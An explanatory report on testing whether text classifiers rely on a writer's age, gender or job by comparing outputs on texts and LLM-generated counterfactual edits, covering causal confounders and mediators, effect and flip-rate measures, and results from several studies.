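# Testing whether text classifiers rely on who the writer is, using counterfactual edits made by language models

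## What does editing a text tell you about a classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are the tools websites use to screen comments for abuse. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count sorting mail and grading homework as classification too.

Most classifiers first compute the probability that a text x belongs to the category in question, written P(y = 1 | x) in *Logistic Regression*, an older draft chapter of the same textbook. They then use a threshold, often 0.5, to turn the probability into a label. Below, f(x) stands for the probability and "label" for the resulting category. A test can measure changes in either, and the choice between them matters.

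A classifier should judge what a text says, but texts also carry signs of who wrote them, such as slang, spelling or a passing mention of a grandchild. In *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) showed that simple models could predict a Twitter user's age, gender, race and country from the text of a tweet more often than chance, with age the easiest to predict. A given classifier may not use this information, however. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) stress in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that a model can encode many features that play no part in its decisions. A classifier *relies* on an attribute only if changing the attribute changes its output.

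To test directly whether a classifier relies on an attribute of the writer, a tester can run it on a text and on a *counterfactual edit* of that text, then compare the outputs. A counterfactual edit is a rewrite meant to change only one chosen attribute, the *target attribute*. Anything else the rewrite changes, such as tone, length or grammar, is an *off-target change* and can make the comparison misleading.

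### Why a gap between groups is not enough

An easier test would be to collect texts by two groups of writers and compare how the classifier labels them. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) did this in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained abusive-language classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets, then ran them on tweets by users whose language resembled that of either Black or white Americans. One classifier labelled about 17% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones.

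That disparity matters to anyone whose posts disappear because of it, but it doesn't show what causes it. Davidson and colleagues suspected that differences in word frequency drove part of their result. For example, one variant of a racial slur that often causes false alarms occurred in about 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When they compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, the gap shrank in most cases but persisted.

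The tweets in that study had group labels derived from the users' own words. Huang and colleagues objected that a classifier may then treat the groups differently because of the words that defined them, so they estimated race, age and gender from profile photographs instead. With these labels, the slurs that earlier work had linked to Black users correlated more strongly with white users. Errors still differed between groups of writers. For one neural network, the false positive rates for younger and older English-language users differed from the overall rate by a combined 11.8 percentage points. The new labels put the correlation between group and error rate on firmer ground, but they don't show that a writer's group causes the errors.

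In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) constructed two different causal stories that yield exactly the same joint distribution of true labels, group membership and scores. A test that uses only those three things must give the same result for both, however carefully the groups are chosen. Adding the classifier's input features barely helps without assumptions about what causes what.

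Equal error rates do not rule out reliance either. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which two identity terms appear only in different contexts. A classifier could label every real comment correctly, and so have equal error rates, yet give a different answer when somebody swaps one term for the other.

Editing a text gives a different kind of evidence from comparing groups of writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors, which are classifiers that label a text as written by a person or by AI. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled as AI-written 61% of 91 essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*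 (Liang, 2025). They were almost always right on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. This gap alone doesn't show that the detectors rely on who the writer is, because the two sets of essays could differ in many other ways. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, and the American ones came from the dataset of a contest for essay-scoring software.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and false alarms fell significantly. When they asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, false alarms rose. The edits changed a sign of who the writer was, and each essay was compared with its own edited version, so differences between the two collections cannot explain the result. The detectors were probably responding to how predictable the wording was rather than to nativeness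 itself. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged contained unusually predictable words, and so did the simplified American essays.

### Measuring the change

Write x for the original text and x′ for the edited copy. Gat and colleagues estimate the effect of the target attribute on a single text by simple subtraction:

individual effect = f(x′) − f(x)

The *average effect* is the mean of the individual effects over many texts. The *flip rate* is the share of texts whose label changes after the edit. The individual effects, average effect and flip rate all come from the same pairs of outputs, but they can give very different impressions of the classifier.

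Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a tweet is abusive, with a threshold of 0.5. An edit changes the tweet's writer from a teenager to a pensioner. The tweets and probabilities in this table are invented.

| Original tweet | Edited tweet | f(x) | f(x′) | Individual effect | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus late again, missed first period. Useless company. | Bus late again, missed my pension appointment. Useless company. | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.24 | yes |
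| Just turned 17 and the council still hasn't fixed our road. Clowns. | Just turned 71 and the council still hasn't fixed our road. Clowns. | 0.31 | 0.49 | +0.18 | no |
| My classmates love the new park. I think it's a mess. | My grandchildren love the new park. I think it's a mess. | 0.12 | 0.33 | +0.21 | no |
| Saw that idiot mayor on my way home from school. Resign. | Saw that idiot mayor on my way home from bingo. Resign. | 0.91 | 0.76 | −0.15 | no |

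The writer's age moved each of the four scores by at least 0.15, but the shifts went in opposite directions and averaged exactly zero. Someone who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that age makes no difference.

The flip rate is 25%, but it misses most of the movement in the scores. The park tweet's score nearly tripled but doesn't count as a flip because it stayed below the threshold, while a much smaller change, from 0.49 to 0.51, would count. The flip rate also depends on where the threshold is set. At 0.4, the council tweet would flip as well, raising the rate to 50%, and at 0.7 no tweet would flip.

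One remedy is to drop the signs before averaging. Garg and colleagues do this in their measure, the mean of |f(x) − f(x′)|, which is 0.195 for these four tweets. But almost any rewording moves a score a little, and without signs this noise raises the average instead of cancelling out. Which figure to use depends on the question. A platform needs the signs to find out whether it flags pensioners more often than teenagers, other things equal, while a person who wants to know whether their own tweet would have survived had they been older needs the individual effect.

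### What the edit should hold fixed

To change one attribute of the writer and leave everything else as it was, the tester has to decide what counts as "everything else". This requires some view of how the attribute comes to be connected with the rest of the text.

Suppose a town council uses a classifier to mark residents' letters as urgent or routine, and we want to know whether it relies on the writer being a farmer. People in a low-lying village outside the town are more likely to be farmers. They are also more likely to write about floods, and letters about floods tend to score as urgent. So where the writer lives is a *confounder*, something that influences both the target attribute and the outcome. If a rewrite turns the farmer into a teacher and, to stay plausible, also moves her to the town centre and drops the flood, the score may fall sharply for reasons unrelated to her job. The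 edit therefore has to keep the village and the flood.

Now suppose the farmer's letter mentions cattle stranded by the water. She mentions them because she is a farmer, and they make the letter sound more urgent. The cattle are a *mediator*, something through which the job affects the outcome. Two edits are defensible. One changes only the stated job and keeps the cattle, which measures the *direct effect*. The other also replaces the cattle with something a teacher would mention, perhaps that her pupils can't reach the school, which measures the *total effect*. The two effects can differ a good deal, and which one is relevant to a complaint of unfairness depends on whether the cattle are a legitimate reason for urgency.

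Gat and colleagues build this reasoning into the LLM's prompt, which lists the attribute to change and the confounders to hold fixed. The prompt can also include a note that mediators may change as a result of the edit. A tester who wants the direct effect lists the mediators with the things to hold fixed instead.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, call an association spurious when it comes from confounding and not from a causal path. They point out that ordinary statistics cannot separate spurious associations from genuine ones, since both help to predict the label. A film's genre may predict whether its reviews are favourable, but changing the genre does not turn a hostile review into a kind one. Genre is then a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing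 on the correct answer.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Much of the literature uses "counterfactual" in a different sense. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people who receive an automated decision should learn what would have changed it. Their example is a loan applicant who was turned down on an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan on £45,000. This kind of explanation starts from a different decision and works back to the smallest change that would have produced it.

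For text, the analogous task is to find any small edit that changes the label. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) have an LLM rewrite a text, then run the classifier on the result. They send failed attempts back to the LLM with feedback until the label changes or the attempts run out. They score the method by its flip rate, using the same formula as above, with a high rate meaning success. With the largest of their three LLMs and all kinds of feedback combined, the rate reached 100% on film reviews.

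To test whether a classifier relies on an attribute of the writer, a tester first edits the text to change that attribute, then records the classifier's output. A flip rate of 100% after a change in the writer's age would be an alarming finding about the classifier, not a success for the editing method. The tester must not keep rewriting until the label flips, because that would select edits for the effect being tested. If the edits are made without consulting the classifier, the same pairs of texts can also be used to compare any number of classifiers. This report uses "counterfactual edit" only for an edit of a chosen attribute.

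Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are also hard to tell apart. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, distinguishes them by the correct label, which stays the same in an adversarial example even though the classifier's output changes. By that standard, a tweet whose predicted label changes when only the writer's age changes looks like an adversarial example, at least when age doesn't affect the correct label. Garg and colleagues accept this overlap and describe their own edited sentences as a special kind of adversarial example.

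### From word lists to language models

The earliest edits did not use a language model. Researchers wrote a template such as "I am a [adjective] [identity]" and filled the gaps from a list. Davidson and colleagues recount that Dixon and colleagues (2018) used sentences of this kind and found that Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, tended to give high toxicity scores to harmless statements like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" had appeared as an insult so often in the training data that the classifier associated the word itself with toxicity.

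Garg and colleagues swapped identity terms in real comments, using a list of 50 terms. Their most quoted example is a pair of invented sentences. A baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They acknowledged that swapping single words cannot turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple", because two words have to change together. They also acknowledged that some swaps should change the score. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that scored both the same would be wrong.

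People can make edits that word lists cannot. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the verdict reversed and nothing else changed unnecessarily. These edits changed a review's content rather than anyone's identity, and were mainly meant to provide better training data. One neural network's accuracy dropped from 79.3% on the original reviews to 55.7% on the rewritten ones, which showed how much it had relied on the wrong features. Human editing was expensive, though. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes per review, at $0.65 a revision, and the whole project, which also covered pairs of short sentences, cost $10,778. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared sources of such training data for detecting sexism and hate speech, and found that human edits were the most effective, with ChatGPT's a close second. The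 automatic edits often didn't change enough to reverse the correct label.

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) uses an LLM to edit texts because word lists ignore grammar and context, miss subtle references to a group, and can only reveal problems that the list's author already had in mind. One comment in the paper argues that headscarves are a cultural choice, not a religious requirement, because some Muslim women don't wear them. Told to "make this not about Muslims", the LLM replaced headscarves with yarmulkes and Muslim women with Jewish men. A word list that only swapped "Muslim" for "Jewish" would have produced Jewish women in headscarves. The LLM's edit was still imperfect, because it also changed the gender of the people discussed and added a grammatical article that the commenter had left out.

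Their procedure drew up to 16 rewrites per comment from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Automatic filters discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention the group, and three authors rated the best remaining candidate. A rewrite passed if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, should get the same label as the original and stayed reasonably close in meaning. On comments about Islam, 62% of the LLM's rewrites passed, against 84.5% for a word list that substituted Christian terms. On comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, the two methods passed at about the same rate, though the word-list results covered only 20 comments per topic.

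When Fryer and colleagues ran the successful rewrites through Perspective, replacing Islamic terms with Christian ones lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 on average, while the LLM's rewrites lowered it by 0.15. They suggest that the classifier may treat any mention of religion as a sign of toxicity, in which case a word list that swaps one religion for another will miss most of the problem. That is plausible, but their samples were small, and the LLM's freer rewrites may also have moved the score by changing unrelated parts of the text. They reported changes in score instead of changes in label because websites set different thresholds, and because a large change far from the threshold can reveal a problem before it affects anyone. Nobody will be able to repeat the measurement on Perspective after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's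 last day.

The headscarf edit, like the identity swaps of Garg and colleagues, changes who is mentioned without changing who writes. The writer could be of any age, gender, job or faith, whether the comment is about headscarves or yarmulkes. An edit aimed at the writer would have to keep the headscarves and the argument but make the comment come from, say, a retired nurse instead of a student.

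## How do you change one aspect of a text and keep the rest?

A writer's age or job is hard to edit because signs of it can appear anywhere in a text. Opinions in a restaurant review are easier, because customers usually say outright what they thought of the food or the service. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable so that only the verdict on the food, service, ambiance or noise changed. The edits, which did not alter the writer's identity, brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

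Each editor had a goal, such as making the verdict on the food negative or removing it altogether. Five workers then labelled every text positive, negative or unknown on each aspect, and five rated it from one to five stars. This is one pair from the collection:

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The food was average, but the service was terrible. | The food was above average, but the service was terrible. |
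| Labels for food | 3 negative, 1 unknown, 1 positive | 5 positive |
| Star ratings | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |

One added word turned the majority label for the food from negative to positive and raised the majority rating by a star.

Because people rated both versions, such pairs show how much a classifier's prediction should change, as well as whether it does. When the description of the service changed from negative to positive, human ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, while the predictions of a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, rose by 1.42. For food, human ratings rose by 1.84 and the classifier's predictions by 1.90. Abraham and colleagues considered the match good overall, but the classifier gave service about 45% more weight than the human raters did.

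In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the target aspect matched the editor's goal, but some edits changed other things too. One worker, who had to add a complaint about noise, changed "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant" to "At the heart of it, this is an extremely loud restaurant", which removed the remark about the hotel. Two other edits, both of the same review, read "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The collection lists this pair as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, but the majority rating also rose from one star to five. Anyone who subtracted a classifier's outputs for these two sentences would attribute the whole difference to ambiance.

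### From a causal graph to a prompt

Gat and colleagues replaced the human editors with an LLM. Their method starts with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. In the graph for the restaurant reviews, the unobserved circumstances of the visit influence all four aspects. Expensive restaurants, for example, may tend to have both good food and good service, so the two are correlated in real reviews even if neither causes the other. The four aspects influence the text and the star rating. Style and length also influence the text, which is the classifier's only input.

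The causal graph determines which attributes the edit has to hold fixed. Gat and colleagues choose them using the back-door criterion, a standard rule from causal inference. The chosen attributes must block every path between the target attribute and the output that begins with an arrow pointing into the target, and they must not include anything the target influences. If the target is service, the edit holds food, ambiance and noise fixed. It does not hold the star rating fixed, because service influences the rating. An editor who had to make the waiter friendly and keep the review at four stars would need to make something else worse, such as the food.

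The prompt then states both the change and the list of what to keep fixed. Gat and colleagues use a message from a patient with a severe cough, a sore throat and a muted sense of taste, and they edit the cough rather than the patient's identity. In their causal graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, so loss of taste is a confounder. A bad cough can also cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. To measure the direct effect of the cough, they told GPT-4 to make the cough milder and "Keep the symptom of lack of taste and sore throat fixed." GPT-4 rewrote the words about the cough and copied the rest of the message.

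For the total effect, they took the sore throat off the list and added the sentence "Notice that a cough could impact the sore throat." In one of the resulting messages, the throat still made swallowing "a bit painful, though not severely so". In the other, it was only slightly sore. Either could be right for a particular patient, but an average over many patients also depends on how often a milder cough comes with a milder sore throat. Gat and colleagues warn that an LLM may get that proportion wrong. They suggest weighting each edit to correct for this, which requires knowing the true proportion.

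The LLM then generates one or more edits. Its prompt can contain instructions alone (*zero-shot*) or instructions with finished examples (*few-shot*). Gat and colleagues used three human edits per prompt, so 12 were enough to cover all four aspects.

Finally, the tester runs the classifier on the original and on each edit, and calculates the difference between each edit's output and the original's. A classifier that predicts star ratings gives five probabilities, one for each number of stars, so the individual effect is a list of five differences.

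Abraham and colleagues invented the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," which Gat and colleagues reuse. If the goal is to make the service positive, "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter" is a good edit because it changes only the service. "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" is a bad one because it removes the decor and still describes the waiter as rude. A check on the target attribute would catch this second edit.

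It would not catch "Excellent lobster and friendly waiter", which improves the service but also drops the mention of the decor. In the illustration by Abraham and colleagues, the original review has four stars, the version with the friendly waiter has five, and a version that drops only the decor has three. If the effects of the two changes add up, the faulty edit also gets four stars, and a tester who used it would conclude that a rude waiter makes no difference to the rating.

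### How close did the LLM come to human editors?

To test whether the LLM's edits were good enough, Gat and colleagues estimated each effect twice, once with the human edit from CEBaB and once with a substitute. The error is the distance between the two estimates. They calculated it for 24 kinds of change and five classifiers, using three measures of distance that compare the effect's direction, its size, and both together. The figures below are averages over all of these. They have no natural unit and are useful mainly for comparing methods.

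Some of the substitutes were edits, and others came from *matching*, which uses a similar existing text instead. If the original review complains about the waiter, a matching method looks for another customer's review that praises the service. The simplest version picks one at random. The best version used a language model trained to rank texts by how close they are to the original. It learned to put correct LLM edits first, then real reviews that agree with the original on the other aspects, then faulty edits, such as the one that lost the decor, and finally reviews that disagree on the other aspects.

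| Substitute for the human edit | Error with one | Error with ten, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by T5, fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, few-shot | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

All three kinds of edit came much closer to the human standard than any kind of matching did. T5, a far smaller model than ChatGPT, came closest, but it had trained on other human edits from CEBaB. This gave it an advantage, because it had learned how those workers liked to edit, and the error measures closeness to edits by the same pool of workers. I would put more weight on the zero-shot result, since ChatGPT got almost as close without seeing any human edits.

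Matching's errors came mainly from a lack of good candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, their best method usually found them, and its error fell to 0.09. Nobody has such a pool in practice. But matching took only 0.27 seconds to process 100 reviews, while zero-shot ChatGPT took about 245 seconds.

These results are from 2023 and are based on treating the human edits as correct. A later benchmark reversed the ranking of the methods. The edits also changed what a review says, although Gat and colleagues later edited tweets to change the writer's age, gender or job.

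### Why ten edits are better than one

Averaging ten substitutes lowered the error of every method. Gat and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Write x* for the text the customer would really have written if the service had been better, and x̃ for the LLM's attempt at it. Then

f(x̃) = f(x*) + ε

where ε is an error that is positive for some attempts and negative for others, with a mean of zero. One attempt may praise the waiter a little too warmly and the next not warmly enough. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², the average of K attempts has an error with variance σ²/K, so its typical size shrinks by a factor of √K.

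Averaging ten edits would remove about two thirds of the error if their mistakes cancelled out, but the actual improvement for the three kinds of edit was between 7% and 14%. Part of the gap arises because the standard of comparison is a human edit, which is also just one of many possible versions and has its own error. But even if that error were as large as the LLM's, the total should have fallen by roughly a quarter. The ten edits probably share some mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. If ChatGPT makes the whole review more polite whenever it makes the waiter friendlier, all ten edits will be too polite, and so will their average. Generating more edits would leave this error in place while making the tester more confident in the result.

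Averaging has a different limit in matching, because each additional match is less similar to the original than the one before. For one of the classifiers, the error of the best matching method began to rise after about 20 matches, and with more than 100 it was higher than with a single match.

### Editing one phrase and checking the rest

You can prompt an LLM to leave the other aspects alone, but that doesn't guarantee it will. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, restrict what the model may rewrite and then check the result. They use mainly laptop reviews and study classifiers that label the sentiment about each aspect of a product separately. Their edits change an opinion about the product rather than the reviewer's identity.

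To change only the opinion about the battery in "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull", a program first finds the words that express that opinion. It scores each word by how near it is to "battery" and how directly the grammar connects the two, then selects the stretch with the highest total. A language model rewrites only that stretch, and the program puts the new words back into the sentence. The result is "The battery drains quickly, but the screen is dull."

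A second pass repairs the grammar. This pass can change any part of the sentence, so it may also alter the other aspects, and every candidate must pass several checks. The verdict on the target must have flipped, and the verdicts on all other aspects must be unchanged. The new sentence must also be fluent, close to the original in meaning and wording, and free of contradictions. "The trackpad is poor and smooth" fails the last check because "poor" is criticism and "smooth" is praise of the same trackpad.

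Another check represents the original and edited sentences as graphs of their meaning, with links such as the one between a product and its part. It leaves out the opinion that was supposed to change, then divides the number of links the two graphs share by the number that appear in either. A low score suggests that the edit has altered some other fact, such as a comparison or a cause.

Rafiuddin and colleagues compared the full procedure with a plain prompt and with versions that lacked one component:

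| Method | Target verdict flipped | Other verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 84.8% | 64.2% |
| Full procedure | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| Without locating the opinion first | 86.7% | 77.9% |
| Without checking the other aspects | 94.1% | 69.6% |

The plain prompt usually changed the target aspect, but more than a third of its edits also changed the verdict on another aspect. Dropping the check on other aspects (last row) slightly raised the success rate on the target but made the edits much worse, so a high success rate on the target can be misleading.

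These percentages cover only the edits that survived filtering, which for the full procedure was 68.9% of those generated. An average over these edits describes sentences that are easy to edit, and results may differ for the rest. Classifiers also judged which verdicts had flipped and which were unchanged, and Rafiuddin and colleagues leave human validation to future work. The classifier that checks the edits must be different from the one under test, because using the same one would again select edits for the effect being tested.

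Rafiuddin and colleagues used their edits to test four classifiers. The best, based on a model called DeBERTa, classified 87.2% of the original examples correctly. When an edit reversed the opinion on the target aspect, the classifier changed its prediction for that aspect only 72.1% of the time. It kept its predictions for the other aspects 83.5% of the time, so it appeared to be wrong in the remaining 16.5%. But about 9% of the edits also affected another aspect, according to the table above, so faulty edits could account for up to about half of those apparent errors.

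The procedure suits opinions expressed in a single phrase. A writer's age, however, can show in slang, spelling and the choice of examples, which are spread over the whole text, so there is no single passage to isolate.

### Replaying the randomness

The quality of a piece of writing is also spread over the whole text. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) wanted to show students an improved version of their own work that still resembled the original. Their edits change how well a text scores on one criterion, such as organization or wording, and are not meant to change who the student appears to be.

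An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token v a score ℓ(v), then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. A program can make the same choice in another way, by adding an independent random number g(v) to each score and taking the largest total:

next token = the v with the largest ℓ(v) + g(v)

If the random numbers are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, each token is exactly as likely to be chosen as before. All the randomness is now in a list of numbers, which the program can store and reuse.

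A student's text did not come from an LLM, so no such list exists. The program therefore works backwards. It runs the LLM over the student's text and, at each position, draws random numbers under the condition that the student's actual token wins. Then it changes the prompt to ask for a different score and has the LLM write a new text with the old random numbers, multiplied by a constant β:

new token = the v with the largest ℓ′(v) + β·g(v)

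Here ℓ′(v) is the token's score under the new prompt. If the new text is longer than the original, the program draws new random numbers for the extra tokens.

In an invented example, a student wrote "got" where the LLM scores "got" 1.0 and "received" 2.0. The recovered random numbers might be 1.8 for "got" and 0.3 for "received". Adding them to the scores gives 2.8 and 2.3, so "got" has the higher total. The new prompt asks for better language, and the scores move to 0.8 and 2.1. With β = 1, "got" still has the higher total, 2.6 to 2.4, whereas with fresh random numbers "received" would be chosen nearly four times in five. To replace the student's word, the prompt would have to move the scores further, for example to 0.2 and 2.6.

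With β = 1 and no change to the prompt, the procedure returns the student's text word for word. This is useful in a counterfactual edit because any difference in the new text must then come from the change in the prompt. But a high β also makes it harder to reach the requested score, and McNichols and colleagues set β to 0.1 or lower in their main comparison. At that level, the old random numbers bias the new text only slightly towards the student's wording.

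They also trained the LLM on student writing, then on pairs of real student texts, only one of which had the requested score. They evaluated the rewrites with two measures. For *similarity*, they divided the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from one. *Validity* is the agreement between the requested score and the score a separate grading model gave, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

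On summaries by American schoolchildren, the Gumbel Machine scored 0.391 for similarity and 0.668 for validity. Prompting the same small LLM (8 billion parameters) for a minimal edit, modelled on the method of Gat and colleagues, scored 0.314 and 0.183. Prompting Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model from Anthropic, worked far better. Similarity was 0.359 and validity 0.604 when the prompt included example texts for each score, and 0.554 and 0.434 when it gave instructions to find and replace the relevant phrases. A tester with access to a strong LLM would therefore gain much less from the Gumbel Machine than the first comparison suggests.

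Most of the gain in validity came from the training. Without the recovered random numbers, the trained model scored 0.324 for similarity and 0.688 for validity, so replaying them increased similarity somewhat with almost no loss of validity. On longer essays by university students learning English, replaying them raised similarity from 0.224 to 0.477 but lowered validity from 0.608 to 0.404.

Four teachers compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries without knowing which method had produced each one. Excluding ties, they judged the Gumbel Machine's version closer to the student's own text 62% of the time. In one case, the Gumbel Machine kept a summary about ecological pyramids almost word for word and added two sentences, while the minimal-edit prompt reorganized the whole summary.

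Even the better rewrites change too much of the text for testing a classifier. A similarity of 0.391 means the character changes amount to about 61% of the longer text. One student wrote two sentences about Californians and the environment, and the Gumbel Machine expanded them to five and added a survey the student had not mentioned. A teacher may welcome the extra detail, but if a classifier's output changed, the added length or the survey could be the reason.

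## How was a stance classifier tested for reliance on the writer's age, gender and job?

In their second experiment, Gat and colleagues had an LLM edit tweets to change who seemed to have written them, then used the edits to study two stance classifiers. A stance classifier predicts whether the writer of a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a subject, and policymakers and marketers can use these predictions to follow public opinion. If a classifier rated an argument as more opposed whenever it sounded like a farmer's, it would mislead them about what farmers think.

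The tweets came from SemEval-2016, a shared task in which research teams built stance classifiers for the same data. They were about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. People had labelled them for stance, sentiment and the target of the opinion, according to *The SemEval-2016 Stance Dataset*, the collection's home page. The labels did not include the writer's age, gender or job, so Gat and colleagues invented these details.

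The test reused the causal graph from the restaurant reviews, but with the stance replacing the star rating. It replaced the four aspects with the tweet's subject and the writer's age (teenager, elder or unknown), gender (female, male or unknown) and job (farmer, professor or unknown).

### Inventing the writers

Gat and colleagues first divided 4,000 tweets into 1,000 for training, 250 for development, 2,250 as a pool for matching and 500 for testing. Each subject made up a fifth of every part.

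Next, by their account, they took 70% of the tweets and chose two of three attributes (age, gender and job) for a new writer of each one, for example a male professor of unknown age. They asked GPT-4 to edit each tweet "to make it sound as if" such a person had written it, and to label the new tweet as for, against or neutral. They left the other 30% unchanged and recorded all three attributes as unknown.

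Finally, GPT-4 edited each of the 500 test tweets six more times, changing one attribute of the writer each time. These 3,000 edits were the standard of comparison, as the human edits had been for the restaurant reviews. The prompt was almost the same as before, but it also gave the writer's current profile, such as "Age: Unknown, Gender: Female, Job: professor".

The paper gives three counts of these changes, and they are consistent. Three attributes with three possible values each make nine target values. A tweet already has one value of each attribute, which leaves two alternatives for each, or six possible edits. The reported errors are averages over 18 changes because changes from different starting values are counted separately. For example, teenager to elder, unknown to elder and elder to teenager are three changes.

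Unlike the prompt in the cough example, the prompts for the tweets did not list what to keep fixed. GPT-4 had the information that the writer was a female professor, but it was not told to keep her gender and job the same when it changed her age, or to preserve her argument. Her stance was allowed to change by design, because the writer's attributes influence stance in the causal graph.

### One tweet and its rewrites

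Gat and colleagues use a tweet supporting feminism as an illustration. It ends with #SemST, a tag that SemEval added to every tweet in the training data to mark it as part of the task. At first, the writer's age, gender and job are unknown.

GPT-4 then made it sound as if a teenage girl had written it. The new version begins "OMG, like, I totally need feminism cuz" and ends with #JustSaying. In it, the girl complains that "what were you wearing?" shouldn't come up when she tells her stepmom that some guy shouted at her.

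For the test set, GPT-4 rewrote this tweet to change the writer's job from unknown to farmer. The tweet now opens with "Gosh", the writer tells her "ma", and the shouting happened "while I was out in the fields".

Only the mention of fields has much to do with farming. "Gosh" and "ma" suggest a stereotype of country speech, and removing "OMG, like" from the opening also makes the writer sound less like a teenager. If a classifier scored the two versions differently, the reason could be her job, her apparent age or the more old-fashioned wording.

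The #SemST hashtag is another possible problem. If GPT-4 often dropped it, the tag would distinguish original tweets from rewritten ones, and a classifier might learn to use it. Deleting the tag from every tweet before editing, which SemEval allowed participants to do, would have removed this risk.

### Planting the correlation

Gat and colleagues assigned the writers unevenly to create correlations between the writer and the tweet's stance that the classifiers could pick up. The percentages below follow from the proportions they published. The rest of the tweets in each row are neutral.

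| Assigned writer | Support, original label | Oppose, original label | Support, GPT-4's label | Oppose, GPT-4's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager | 48% | 19% | 27% | 10% |
| Elder | 12% | 70% | 9% | 30% |
| Female | 45% | 28% | 28% | 11% |
| Male | 17% | 57% | 10% | 22% |
| Professor | 52% | 25% | 23% | 7% |
| Farmer | 8% | 66% | 8% | 25% |

A classifier trained on the original labels could therefore guess better than chance just by recognizing that a text sounds like an old farmer wrote it. The writer is a spurious feature in the strictest sense because the invented writers cannot have influenced the labels, which people assigned years before GPT-4 invented them.

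The writer also became correlated with the subject. About 58% of the climate tweets originally expressed support and only 4% opposition, whereas opposition was more common than support on the other four subjects. Professors "wrote" 38% of the climate tweets and about a fifth of the rest. The subject is a confounder, so an edit to the writer's job must not change the subject.

The published proportions don't fit the statement that 30% of the tweets kept a wholly unknown writer. If that were true, any two attributes would both be unknown in at least 30% of the tweets, but the actual figures are 8.4% to 11.6%. Age, gender and job are unknown in 41.0%, 47.0% and 43.2% of tweets, which adds up to 131.2%, and the three figures for pairs add up to 31.2%. The share of tweets with at least one unknown attribute is the first sum minus the second, plus the share with all three unknown. That equals 100%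 plus the share with all three unknown. Since the total can't exceed 100%, no tweets can have all three unknown, apart from rounding. The figures would fit a collection in which about 31% of the tweets had one assigned attribute and 69% had two. In that case, GPT-4 presumably rewrote nearly all the tweets, and an "unknown" attribute rarely meant that a tweet was in its writer's own words.

### Two sets of labels, two classifiers

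GPT-4 labeled 64.8% of the tweets neutral, compared with 25.5% in the original labels. About 40% of the tweets went from taking a side to neutral, and only about 3% went from support to opposition or the other way.

Rewriting may have made the tweets' arguments less clear. GPT-4 may also have been less likely than people to infer a stance. SemEval's definitions count indirect evidence, so a tweet that criticizes an opponent of the feminist movement can be labeled as supporting the movement. GPT-4's prompt had no such definitions and gave the subject as a word or two, such as "abortions", whereas the human labels concerned the "Legalization of Abortion". Someone would have to label the rewritten tweets by hand to separate these explanations.

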